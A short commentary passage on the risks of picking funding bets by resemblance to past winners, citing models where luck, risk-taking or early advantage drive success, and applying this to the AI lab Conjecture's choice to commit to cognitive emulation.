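Choosing new bets by their resemblance to past winners is also risky. *A normative theory of luck* reviews several models in which extreme success is a poor guide to merit. In one, competitors are all so skilled that luck decides who comes first. In another, the winners are mostly those who took excessive risks and happened to survive. In a third, early success brings further advantages, so a lucky start can outweigh ability. This is partly true of AI, since a company that raises money early can buy more computing power, build better models and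 then raise more.

Conjecture originally wanted many small teams trying different approaches, but by November 2022 it could afford only one. A donor making 30 grants could reasonably have included Conjecture, though the donor would also have needed to keep track of the other 29. But a reasonable grant does not make it reasonable for Conjecture to have committed entirely to cognitive emulation without an early test.
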